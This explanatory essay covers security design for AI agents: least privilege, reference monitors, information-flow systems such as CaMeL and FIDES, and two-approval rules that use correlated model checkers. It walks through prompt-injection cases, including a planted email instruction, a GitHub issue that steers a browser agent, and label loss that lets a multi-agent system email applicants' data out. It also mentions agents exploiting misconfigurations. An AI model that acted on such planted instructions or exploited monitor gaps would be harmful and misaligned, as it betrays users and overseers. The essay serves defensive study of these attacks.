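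Checking a group of steps in advance can leave an agent with outdated rights. The agency's advisory warns that attackers can exploit such rights in systems that check an agent's rights only once, at startup. Advance permission should therefore cover one short operation and expire soon afterwards.

Some systems, such as a pump that cools a machine, have no safe way to stop. Their designers can learn from a shop's emergency exit, which Smith used to illustrate fail-safe defaults in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. Outsiders can never come in through it, but people inside can get out in an emergency, because the designer decided separately for each direction which error is worse. Whenever the monitor refuses the agent's commands to the pump, a conventional controller should keep the pump running within safe limits.

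### Whose authority the agent uses

A task-specific policy needs a starting point, because an agent should never get more access than the people behind it could grant. Letting the agent log in as its user is the easiest option but a bad one, because the agent then inherits all of the user's access and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted.

Thakker's advice to Help Net Security is to give every agent an identity of its own. An agent that works for one person should carry that person's identity alongside, and may do only what both are allowed to do. With the limits of the task added, the rule is

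rights in use = rights of the agent ∩ rights of the user ∩ rights the task needs,

where ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so there is no single user in the formula. It can read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes an engineer's servers carries her identity. It may propose a change and run a trial of it, but applying the change goes through the same review as a human's would.

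NIST warns against long-lived keys because anyone who obtains one can use it, and many give access to an entire service. A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. A proxy that attaches the credential to each request can keep it hidden from the agent. But neither measure stops a deceived agent from misusing access it properly has, as Thakker points out. The proxy therefore also needs its own list of permitted destinations.

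On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include least-privilege access, infrastructure that is used once and discarded, and strict lists of permitted network addresses. The agencies tell organizations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That expectation fits the PocketOS case much more closely than it fits the 1975 paper's picture of a user who complains when refused access.

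Eleven days later, NIST published ten tenets for managing agents' identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. Each agent should have an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should be involved when the stakes are higher, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The rules for what an agent may do should also be separate from its decisions about what to try, which in effect means the model should not control the policy.

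NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, but some of the missing parts are being developed. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer standard, lets a program request permission for a specific action instead of a broad scope. For example, an agent could request permission only to comment on issue 745, if the service receiving the request agrees to honour it. Transaction Tokens, another newer standard, is meant to help narrow an agent's authority each time it passes work to another agent.

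## Checking every action an agent takes

Even a careful policy has no effect on an action that is never checked against it. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore asked for *complete mediation*, which means checking every access, reliably identifying the source of every request, and treating remembered results of earlier checks with suspicion.

In 2012, Smith judged the principle obsolete because no single checkpoint in a network has enough information to decide whether to allow a request. Agents make it practical again in one respect. A model can only produce text, so ordinary software has to turn that text into an action, and a designer can put a check there. But the check still needs enough information to tell a proper request from an improper one, and getting that information is the hard part for agents.

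### Following one email through the check

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarize the recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of those emails comes from an outsider and contains a planted instruction to forward the newest message in her mailbox to him. In an ordinary agent, the work goes through these steps:

1. The agent's software sends the model Alice's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here the mail-reading tool and a search term. Nothing has happened yet.
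2. The software turns the reply into a proposed call and passes it to the reference monitor, which compares the tool and the arguments with the policy.
3. The monitor approves, the tool fetches the emails, and the software adds them to the model's input.
4. The model proposes its next call. If it follows Alice's request, it proposes to send a summary to her manager. If it follows the planted text, it proposes to send the newest message to the outsider.
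5. The monitor checks this call too. If it refuses, the mail tool does not run, and the software either reports the refusal to the model or stops the task.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and puts the check in the same place, after the model proposes a call and before the software runs it.

The monitor has to check the exact values that the tool will use. If it approves an email to a nickname, and the mail program later looks up that nickname in an address book the agent can edit, the agent can change who receives the email after the approval.

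The monitor also has to cover every way an agent can cause an effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a monitor to consist of several enforcement points, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy on the network, as long as the agent cannot bypass them and together they check every action that matters for security. In the Hugging Face incident, the enforcement points did not check every such action, because a shared package service made outside requests on the agents' behalf.

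### Finding a level where requests have a fixed meaning

A monitor that only checks whether an agent may use a command shell or a browser does little to limit the agent, because either tool can do almost anything. Checking that the command is `python report.py` adds little, because the command's effect depends on the contents of the file. People write policies about customers, payments and messages, but the monitor receives commands, clicks or network traffic. Engineers call this mismatch the *semantic gap*.

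Rules on clicks are too low-level, because a click has no fixed meaning. A rule on intentions, such as "act only to help the customer", is too high-level to check directly. No request includes a reliable statement of its purpose, so the monitor would have to guess, probably with another model.

The best place to enforce a rule is a level where each request has a fixed meaning. When an agent runs shell commands, this is often the operating system, which receives requests to open a file or connect to an address, whichever command produced them. But if the agent reads one customer record and deletes another over the same database connection, the operating system can't distinguish the two actions. The database has to enforce any rule that treats them differently, using its own permissions.

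*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. A user asked the agent to investigate an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The issue contained instructions to collect the user's private email address from Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and send it to the attacker's site. Forbidding the agent to navigate to Hacker News may not prevent such an attack. When the researchers tried this kind of rule on another browser agent, the agent reached the forbidden site by searching for it and clicking on the result.

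ceLLMate instead checks the HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website. However an agent clicks its way to adding a login key on GitLab, the browser ends up sending the same kind of message to the same address. The site's developers publish an *agent sitemap*, which lists these messages and gives each a name, such as "view cart" or "place order". A policy can then permit or refuse the named actions.

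Even this level sometimes lacks information. For example, an agent might be allowed to place an order on Amazon only if the total is below $50. The total appears on the checkout page, which the browser discards before it sends the order, so ceLLMate has to record the total beforehand. If the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page updates, the recorded total is wrong, so the researchers added a proxy that slows the agent down. A complete solution depends on the website, which could, for example, keep the checkout button disabled until the total is correct.

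To test the worst case on GitLab, Meng and colleagues replaced the agent with 12 scripts that directly carried out an attacker's goals, such as deleting a project. ceLLMate blocked all 12 and added 7 to 15 percent to the time needed to load a series of pages. Every attack needed actions outside the policy, which allowed only reading and writing on issues, so the test shows that the interception works but not that the policy was safe. Actions missing from the sitemap remain as exposed as before, and ceLLMate does not yet cover WebSockets, the connections many sites use for live updates.

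### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article of that name by the programmer Norm Hardy. The article describes a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics on its use. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user named that file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

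The operating system had checked the compiler's authority to access the file, when it should have checked the authority of the user who chose the file. Hardy recommended *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that identify an object and carry the permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The user would have no capability for the billing file, so he could not direct the compiler to it.

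An agent is harder to repair in this way. The compiler's programmer knew that the file name came from the user, but a language model reads everything as one stream, so its output does not show whether Alice's request or the outsider's email led to a particular argument. To know who is asking, the designer needs the software around the model to record where each text came from before the texts are combined.

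### "Always allow" is a remembered decision

Many agents ask for approval before they run a command and offer to remember the answer. By the time the agent runs the command again, the requester's authority may have changed, and so may what the command does. For example, a programmer who chooses "always allow" for the command that runs her tests also approves any later changes to the test files, which the agent can edit.

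The agent's situation may also have changed. When Alice approved a command, the agent may have read only her instructions. If it has read a stranger's web page by the time it runs the command again, her approval covers a request that the stranger may have prompted.

Software can reuse approvals more safely by storing each one with the command's exact arguments and a fingerprint of any file the command will run, and by discarding it at the end of the session or as soon as untrusted text enters the model's input. Some rules also require counting how often the agent has used a permission. A policy that lets an agent check out a cart under $50 would also let it check out two $49 carts, so ceLLMate can keep this count and refuse the second order.

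### CaMeL: decide the steps before reading the mail

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system, CaMeL, in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. The privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions and writes a program in Python. For Alice's request, a simplified version would be:

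```
mail = read_mail(about="project")
text = quarantined_model("Summarize this", mail)
send_mail(to="manager", body=text)
```

An interpreter, a program that carries out Python instructions one by one, then runs this code. It fetches the emails and stores them as `mail`. The privileged model never reads them, but the quarantined model does and returns a summary. If the quarantined model follows the planted instruction, it can write a bad summary, but it cannot add a second call to `send_mail`, because the code was complete before it read the emails. Untrusted data can influence which of the code's existing branches runs, but it cannot create a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*.

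Using a quarantined model does not solve the whole problem. Willison discusses a request to send a client a document, where meeting notes contain the document's name and the client's address. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit them can replace it with their own. The program then runs as planned and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they differ from Hardy's tokens. When the program computes one value from another, the interpreter carries the labels over. Before each tool call, it checks the labels on the arguments against a policy. A policy for the mail tool might refuse any recipient who is not allowed to read the document. The substituted address would then fail the check, even though the call was part of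 the plan.

This is *information-flow control*. The data carries the information needed for the decision, which Smith thought a checkpoint would lack. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) presents CaMeL as established security engineering, with boundaries that hold even if an attacker compromises one of the models.

With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark under a strict policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* a loss of up to 30 percent for systems of this kind. Some of this loss is inherent. CaMeL cannot carry out "do whatever the email from Julia asks", because the privileged model would have to write the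 program without knowing what the email says.

### Where CaMeL's protection leaks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system of cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinator then told a notification agent to send the summary and included the summary's text in the message. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

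Every interpreter had worked correctly, but the text lost its label when it passed from one agent to the next. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the values. On their extension of AgentDojo to groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 percent is a poor estimate of the risk from an attacker who knows that labels are lost between agents, since the researchers had built an attack that exploited this. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

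Another leak concerns what a program does not do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes cases in which CaMeL fails to label a value because the program did not take a branch. Consider these lines:

```
urgent = False
if "merger" in mail:
    urgent = True
```

If the word is absent, the last line does not run, and `urgent` keeps its original value without acquiring the email's label. Anyone who learns that value also learns that the email does not mention a merger. Each such leak reveals one yes-or-no answer, which most information-flow systems tolerate, but a program with many such tests could reveal much more. An outsider cannot insert the tests, because the privileged model writes the program from trusted text, but the model may still write tests that happen to leak information.

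Tallam and Miller describe a related leak through behaviour that others can observe. If a secret number determines how many times a program contacts a website, anyone who can read the site's access log can learn the number by counting the visits, even though no message contains it. They suggest limiting such loops or combining the requests into one.

### How labels spread until nothing is allowed

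A designer might hope to skip the second model and simply label everything that an ordinary agent reads. Costa and colleagues explain the usual rules for combining labels. If a new text *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

and *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. These are cautious rules, because nobody can tell which parts of a model's input affected its output.

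Suppose Alice's agent reads her calendar, which she and her manager may see; a salary table, which she and the personnel office may see; and a public web page that anyone could have written. Alice then asks the agent to tell her manager that the meeting is at three. That message depends only on the calendar, but the software has to assume that it depends on all three sources. It therefore labels the message as readable only by Alice, because only she appears on both restricted lists, and as untrusted, because of the web page. The monitor then refuses to send the message, even though it is harmless. After a few more documents, the result is *label explosion*, in which nearly everything the agent writes carries the most restrictive label and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to allow.

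FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids much of this by hiding untrusted data from the model. When a tool returns such data, the software stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool or ask a quarantined model about the contents. Unlike CaMeL, which needs a complete program in advance, FIDES lets the model choose one call at a time. The model can open a variable if it has to, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. The monitor then refuses *consequential* calls, such as a bank transfer, but may still allow a message to people already entitled to read the contents.

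FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering "yes" or "no", for example when Alice wants her agent to check her email for meeting requests. A policy may let the agent act on that answer, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. The attacker can still influence which answer the model gives, so a meeting he invented may end up in Alice's calendar.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

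| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovered a good part of the task completion lost to the label checks, except in travel, where most tools were safe to use with untrusted text and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures were intended, such as those on several banking tasks that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

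The checks were also necessary. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, because its model could open a variable and follow instructions inside it. With the checks, the benchmark scored a few attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues examined these by hand and found no real successes. However, they had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, and a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

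The three systems check different things, so a designer may need more than one of them:

| | CaMeL | FIDES | ceLLMate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | tool calls in a program written beforehand | tool calls chosen one at a time | messages from the browser to a website |
| Does it track where data came from? | yes | yes | no |
| What can untrusted text change? | values, and which existing branch runs | also the plan, once the model opens a variable | anything within the permitted actions |
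| What it depends on | tools with clear meanings | tools with clear meanings, and labelled data | an accurate sitemap |

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL assumes that tools have clear meanings, but a browser agent's clicks do not. Researchers have extended CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, but Meng and colleagues note that an attacker can still change what appears on the screen and so steer the program into the wrong branch.

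### Letting some data through on purpose

An agent that never acts on untrusted text or releases restricted information can't do many ordinary jobs. Information-flow systems therefore allow two kinds of exception. *Declassification* allows the release of information whose label would otherwise prevent it. *Endorsement* allows untrusted data to count as trusted for some purpose.

Kolluri and colleagues used endorsement in PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The user has to approve all ten actions if the agent opens the email as untrusted text, but if she reads the email and endorses it, the agent can take them without asking again. PRUDENTIA also gives its model the policy and the current labels so that it can plan around likely refusals. The model has to justify opening a variable before it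 does so.

Endorsement saves effort by relying on one decision. If Alice overlooks a planted eleventh item, the monitor will treat it as her own wish. She should therefore endorse only text short enough to read in full. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication establishes where a text came from, not whether it is safe, so a verified sender is not enough.

PRUDENTIA's agent asks the user about each action instead of relying on a general declassification mechanism, because Kolluri and colleagues thought that whether a person would want to release private information depends too much on the situation. Their policies do let an agent send restricted information if it decided to before any untrusted text could have influenced it, on the assumption that the user wanted the information sent.

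Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair. Researchers had counted only the tasks that a protected agent finished with no human approval, but had compared them with an unprotected agent that never had to ask. In real products, such as GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, a person has to approve most consequential actions. So the researchers counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could finish without any approval, using the model o3-mini:

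- An ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action finished 24.3 percent.
- The same agent with label checks, which asks only when a check fails, finished 35.5 percent.
- FIDES finished 50.1 percent.
- PRUDENTIA finished 59.1 percent.

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES overall (73.2 percent against 75.7) but needed about half as many approvals (19 against 37 across the benchmark). These figures make the checks look much less burdensome than the earlier figures did. But they rest on the assumption that an action which passes the check needs no human review. This is reasonable for prompt injection but not for the model's own mistakes, which the labels do not detect. The group that designed both systems also made the comparison.

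An exception deliberately removes some protection, so it needs more scrutiny than the rules around it. A reviewer should find out who can grant each exception, what text that person reads before granting it, and how long it lasts.

### What a complete check still misses

Checking each call separately is not enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* found incomplete mediation in only three of its eleven attacks, but uncontrolled information flows in all eleven. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential GitLab issue and to comment on a public one. If it copies the confidential text into a public comment, both requests pass ceLLMate's check, because ceLLMate does not track whether something the agent read influenced a later request. Labels would catch this sequence, because the public is not among the confidential issue's permitted readers.

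Other harmful sequences involve no secret. For example, an agent allowed to make payments under $1,000 can make fifty of them. Costa and colleagues note that a monitor could keep the whole history of a task and apply rules to it, such as a daily total. But someone has to foresee a harmful sequence to write a rule against it. A general limit on the number of actions in a session is crude, but it also covers sequences nobody foresaw.

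The monitor also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change the user's password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because an outsider could have written them. The model did not open them to see what the payments were for. It treated a transaction as suspicious based only on its large amount, and changed the password. The monitor correctly allowed the call because the model had used only trusted data.

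Some attacks need no forbidden action by the agent because a person carries them out. Costa and colleagues concede that planted text can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and that their usual policy would let the agent send it. A false summary could do more damage. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside finance address. If the agent repeats the instruction in its summary, an employee may forward the file even though every check on the agent worked.

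Tallam and Miller propose scanning the agent's answers for suspicious instructions, which may help but depends on another fallible classifier. The labels are more reliable. The software already records which sources went into a summary, so it can display them next to the text and warn the reader when one is an outsider's email. If the summary asks for a payment or a file, the employee can open the original and check who is really asking.

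## Requiring two independent approvals for grave decisions

A monitor lets a permitted action through whether or not it makes sense. This is tolerable when somebody can correct the result, but nobody can restore a database after an agent has deleted its last backup, or recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Actions this serious call for *separation of privilege*, the 1975 principle of requiring two keys instead of one.

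Requiring a second key, as Roger Needham suggested in 1973, protects against any single accident, deception or breach of trust only if whatever went wrong with the first keyholder does not also affect the second. This condition is hard to meet when either keyholder is a language model.

The 1975 tutorial mentioned a user who wanted a file to change only if two people agreed. Ordinary permissions could not express this, so the user had to write a small set of programs that controlled all access to the file. Its glossary also defined a *prescript*, a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. An AI agent's approval prompt is a prescript. It provides a second approval only if the agent cannot act without the answer and cannot supply the answer itself.

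### What keeps the keys apart

A safe-deposit box opens only when the customer and the bank both use their keys. The US Air Force kept the launch codes for its Titan II nuclear missiles in a safe with two padlocks, and Smith notes that neither member of the two-person launch team could launch alone. To launch a missile, the crew had to turn two keys at almost the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both, so somebody who stole both keys would still have needed a partner. US military rules also require each of the two people to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step, so that each can check the other.

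If a careless designer lets an agent read two employees' login tokens, the agent can give both approvals itself, so approvals should come from a device the agent cannot reach. Each approval should also apply to only one exact action and expire soon after it is given.

The person who gave the agent its task should not count as the second approver of the result. Otherwise, one person could write code through the agent and then approve it as if it were a colleague's. GitHub adopted this rule for its Copilot coding agent in 2025.

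Approvals from several people on a video call may also count as only one if a single attacker is faking them all. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Dan Carroll of Dell Federal advised employees to confirm sensitive requests by calling back on a number they already know (MeriTalk, 2026), which reaches the colleague through a route the attacker did not choose.

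### Two people for access to weights

AI companies use two-person rules mainly to protect model weights. In June 2024 OpenAI said that granting access to storage for sensitive weights on its research computers required approval from several parties. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. These are the companies' own descriptions, so they are evidence of policy but not of how well the rules work.

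The protection depends on what the second approval covers. If two people approve a grant of access that lasts a month, one dishonest employee can copy the weights alone at any time that month. Requiring two people to approve each export prevents this but interrupts more work. The rule also needs to cover the administrators who can change it, the backups, and any program that reads the weights to run the model. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the files are very large, this limit gives staff time to notice a theft even if both approvers took part in it.

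Splitting an encryption key can enforce the rule more strictly. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret into shares so that any group of shares of a chosen size can reconstruct it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. A company could encrypt a model's stored weights and give shares of the key to several officers. This protects the stored copy but not the one in use, because the computers that run the model need the decrypted weights.

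### How much a second checker adds

The benefit of a second approval depends on how often both checkers miss the same bad action. Suppose each checker misses a bad action with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same actions.

To find the chance that both miss, give each checker a variable that equals 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Each variable has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*), so their covariance is *r* · *p*(1 − *p*). The probability that both equal 1 is the product of the means plus the covariance:

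P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

For checkers that each miss 5 percent of bad actions, this gives:

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.20% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 3.10% | 38% |
| 1 | 5.00% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, bad actions get past both checkers more than twelve times as often as they would if the checkers were independent. Better checkers do not solve the problem. If each checker's miss rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the rate at which both miss a bad action falls a hundredfold when they are independent, but only about tenfold, to 0.3 percent, when the correlation stays at 0.6.

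The formula applies to actions drawn from the same mixture used to measure *p* and *r*. An attacker will look for an action that both checkers miss, so a low correlation on ordinary cases does not guarantee protection against attack.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to get independent checkers by having people work separately. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

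The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all of them on a million more. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99 percent of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they failed together on 1,255.

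Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. One explanation Knight and Leveson gave was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently still make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame.

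Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson had concluded only that a designer could not calculate the reliability of several versions by assuming that they fail independently. They wrote that several versions might still be worth having.

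In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent these shared failures. Many of the failing programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

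Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average program failed 173 times, so voting helped mostly by protecting against picking that program.

### When both keyholders are models

Language models learn from overlapping data, and their developers train them in similar ways, which gives us reason to expect them to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when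 they came from different companies.

This affects models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favour models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51 percent. If an agent and its checker are similar models, the checker may therefore approve the agent's mistakes.

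Adding more models gives little extra independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

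This number cannot rise above 1/*r*, or about 2.6, however many similar judges are added to the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, but item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found even higher correlations among newer and stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had to pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on one set of examples and 0.60 on a second set focused on safety. The bottom rows of the table above are therefore realistic for two leading models, although choosing between responses is a different task from approving an agent's actions.

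Hossain and colleagues found far less overlap, a correlation of 0.07, between leading models and small, openly published ones. The small models were much less accurate, but they can still be useful as a second key. On the first set of examples, the leading models were wrong 11 percent of the time and the small ones 34 percent. With unequal error rates *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

P(both wrong) = *pq* + *r* · √(*p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*)).

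Two leading models from different companies, with a correlation of 0.42, would then both be wrong about 5.3 percent of the time. A leading model and a small one would both be wrong about 4.8 percent of the time. The small model does slightly better as a second key because it makes different mistakes. But it also blocks many more correct decisions, because at least one model in that pair would be wrong in 40 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for the two leading models.

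A designer can measure correlation on a sample of actions that people have already judged. Hossain and colleagues suggest about 100. But the average can mislead. When they changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with a shared bias was wrong together more often, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable. The designer should therefore also read the cases that both checkers missed. Confirming that the two products run on different underlying models also helps, because a fault in a shared model could defeat both.

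Requiring two approvals gives each approver a veto, unlike a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer at most 1.6 percent of the time. A rule that stopped at any disagreement would have caught almost every wrong answer. It would also have stopped on many questions that most of the models got right, and somebody would then have to settle those cases.

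### When a person checks a machine

When a model and a person must both approve a decision, the person usually sees the model's recommendation first, and experiments show that this can lead the person to repeat the model's error. The two approvals may therefore not be independent, even though people do not share a model's training.

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. These students responded to 59 percent of the events the aid failed to report, while students with no aid responded to 97 percent, even though the instruments showed the events to both groups. A second study the following year found that pairs of people missed events and followed wrong advice as often as individuals did. A second person who relies on the same machine may therefore catch very few additional errors.

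Experts also defer to AI systems. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced chose the right category only 20 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Doctors who would have been a good second check working independently therefore failed in more than half of the cases where the check mattered.

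The most direct remedy is to have the person judge the action before seeing the model's verdict. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before relying on an AI, such as asking for their decision before showing the AI's suggestion. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they received a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. When an agent requests a payment, the approver could read the original invoice and enter the expected account number, and ordinary software could compare it with the agent's request. If the approver sees only a summary that the agent wrote, the two approvals are not independent, because the agent controls the evidence for both.

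Giving a model the power to block an action is safer than letting it approve one in a person's place. A model that can only block may stop useful work, but an attacker who deceives it still needs the person's approval. This advantage disappears if the person starts to assume that any action the model doesn't block is safe.

### Two organizations and nuclear weapons

When separate organizations hold the two keys, no single manager can order both keyholders to act. Britain and the United States used this arrangement for the Thor missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963. A British officer held the key that launched a missile, and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead, so neither country could use the weapon alone. An AI company could give an outside firm one share of the key to its stored weights. The firm would need a contract that lets it refuse requests and its own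 way to verify them, because approving everything the company sends would add delay but no protection.

The two-person rule for American nuclear missiles applies to carrying out a launch order, not to the decision to give one. The President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, largely because an attacking missile could arrive within about half an hour. Crews confirm that an order is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked in 1973, while training for missile duty, how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

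Recent commitments on AI and nuclear weapons call for human control, a weaker requirement than two keys. The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use these weapons. The provision sets no penalty and bans no particular system. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no means of verification.

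Both commitments leave room for AI in the systems that detect an attack and advise the decision-maker. The experiments on deference suggest this gap is serious. If a model wrongly reports incoming missiles and the president has only minutes to decide, a human still makes the decision, but with little independent evidence. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. Even then, the people who check a warning need a separate source, such as radar to check a satellite's report.

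### Delay, shared blame and emergencies

Each additional required approval can also block a legitimate action. If two independent checkers each wrongly refuse 5 percent of good requests, together they block 9.75 percent. If their wrongful refusals have a correlation of 0.6, they block 6.9 percent. Independence therefore makes a two-approval rule safer but also causes it to block more legitimate actions.

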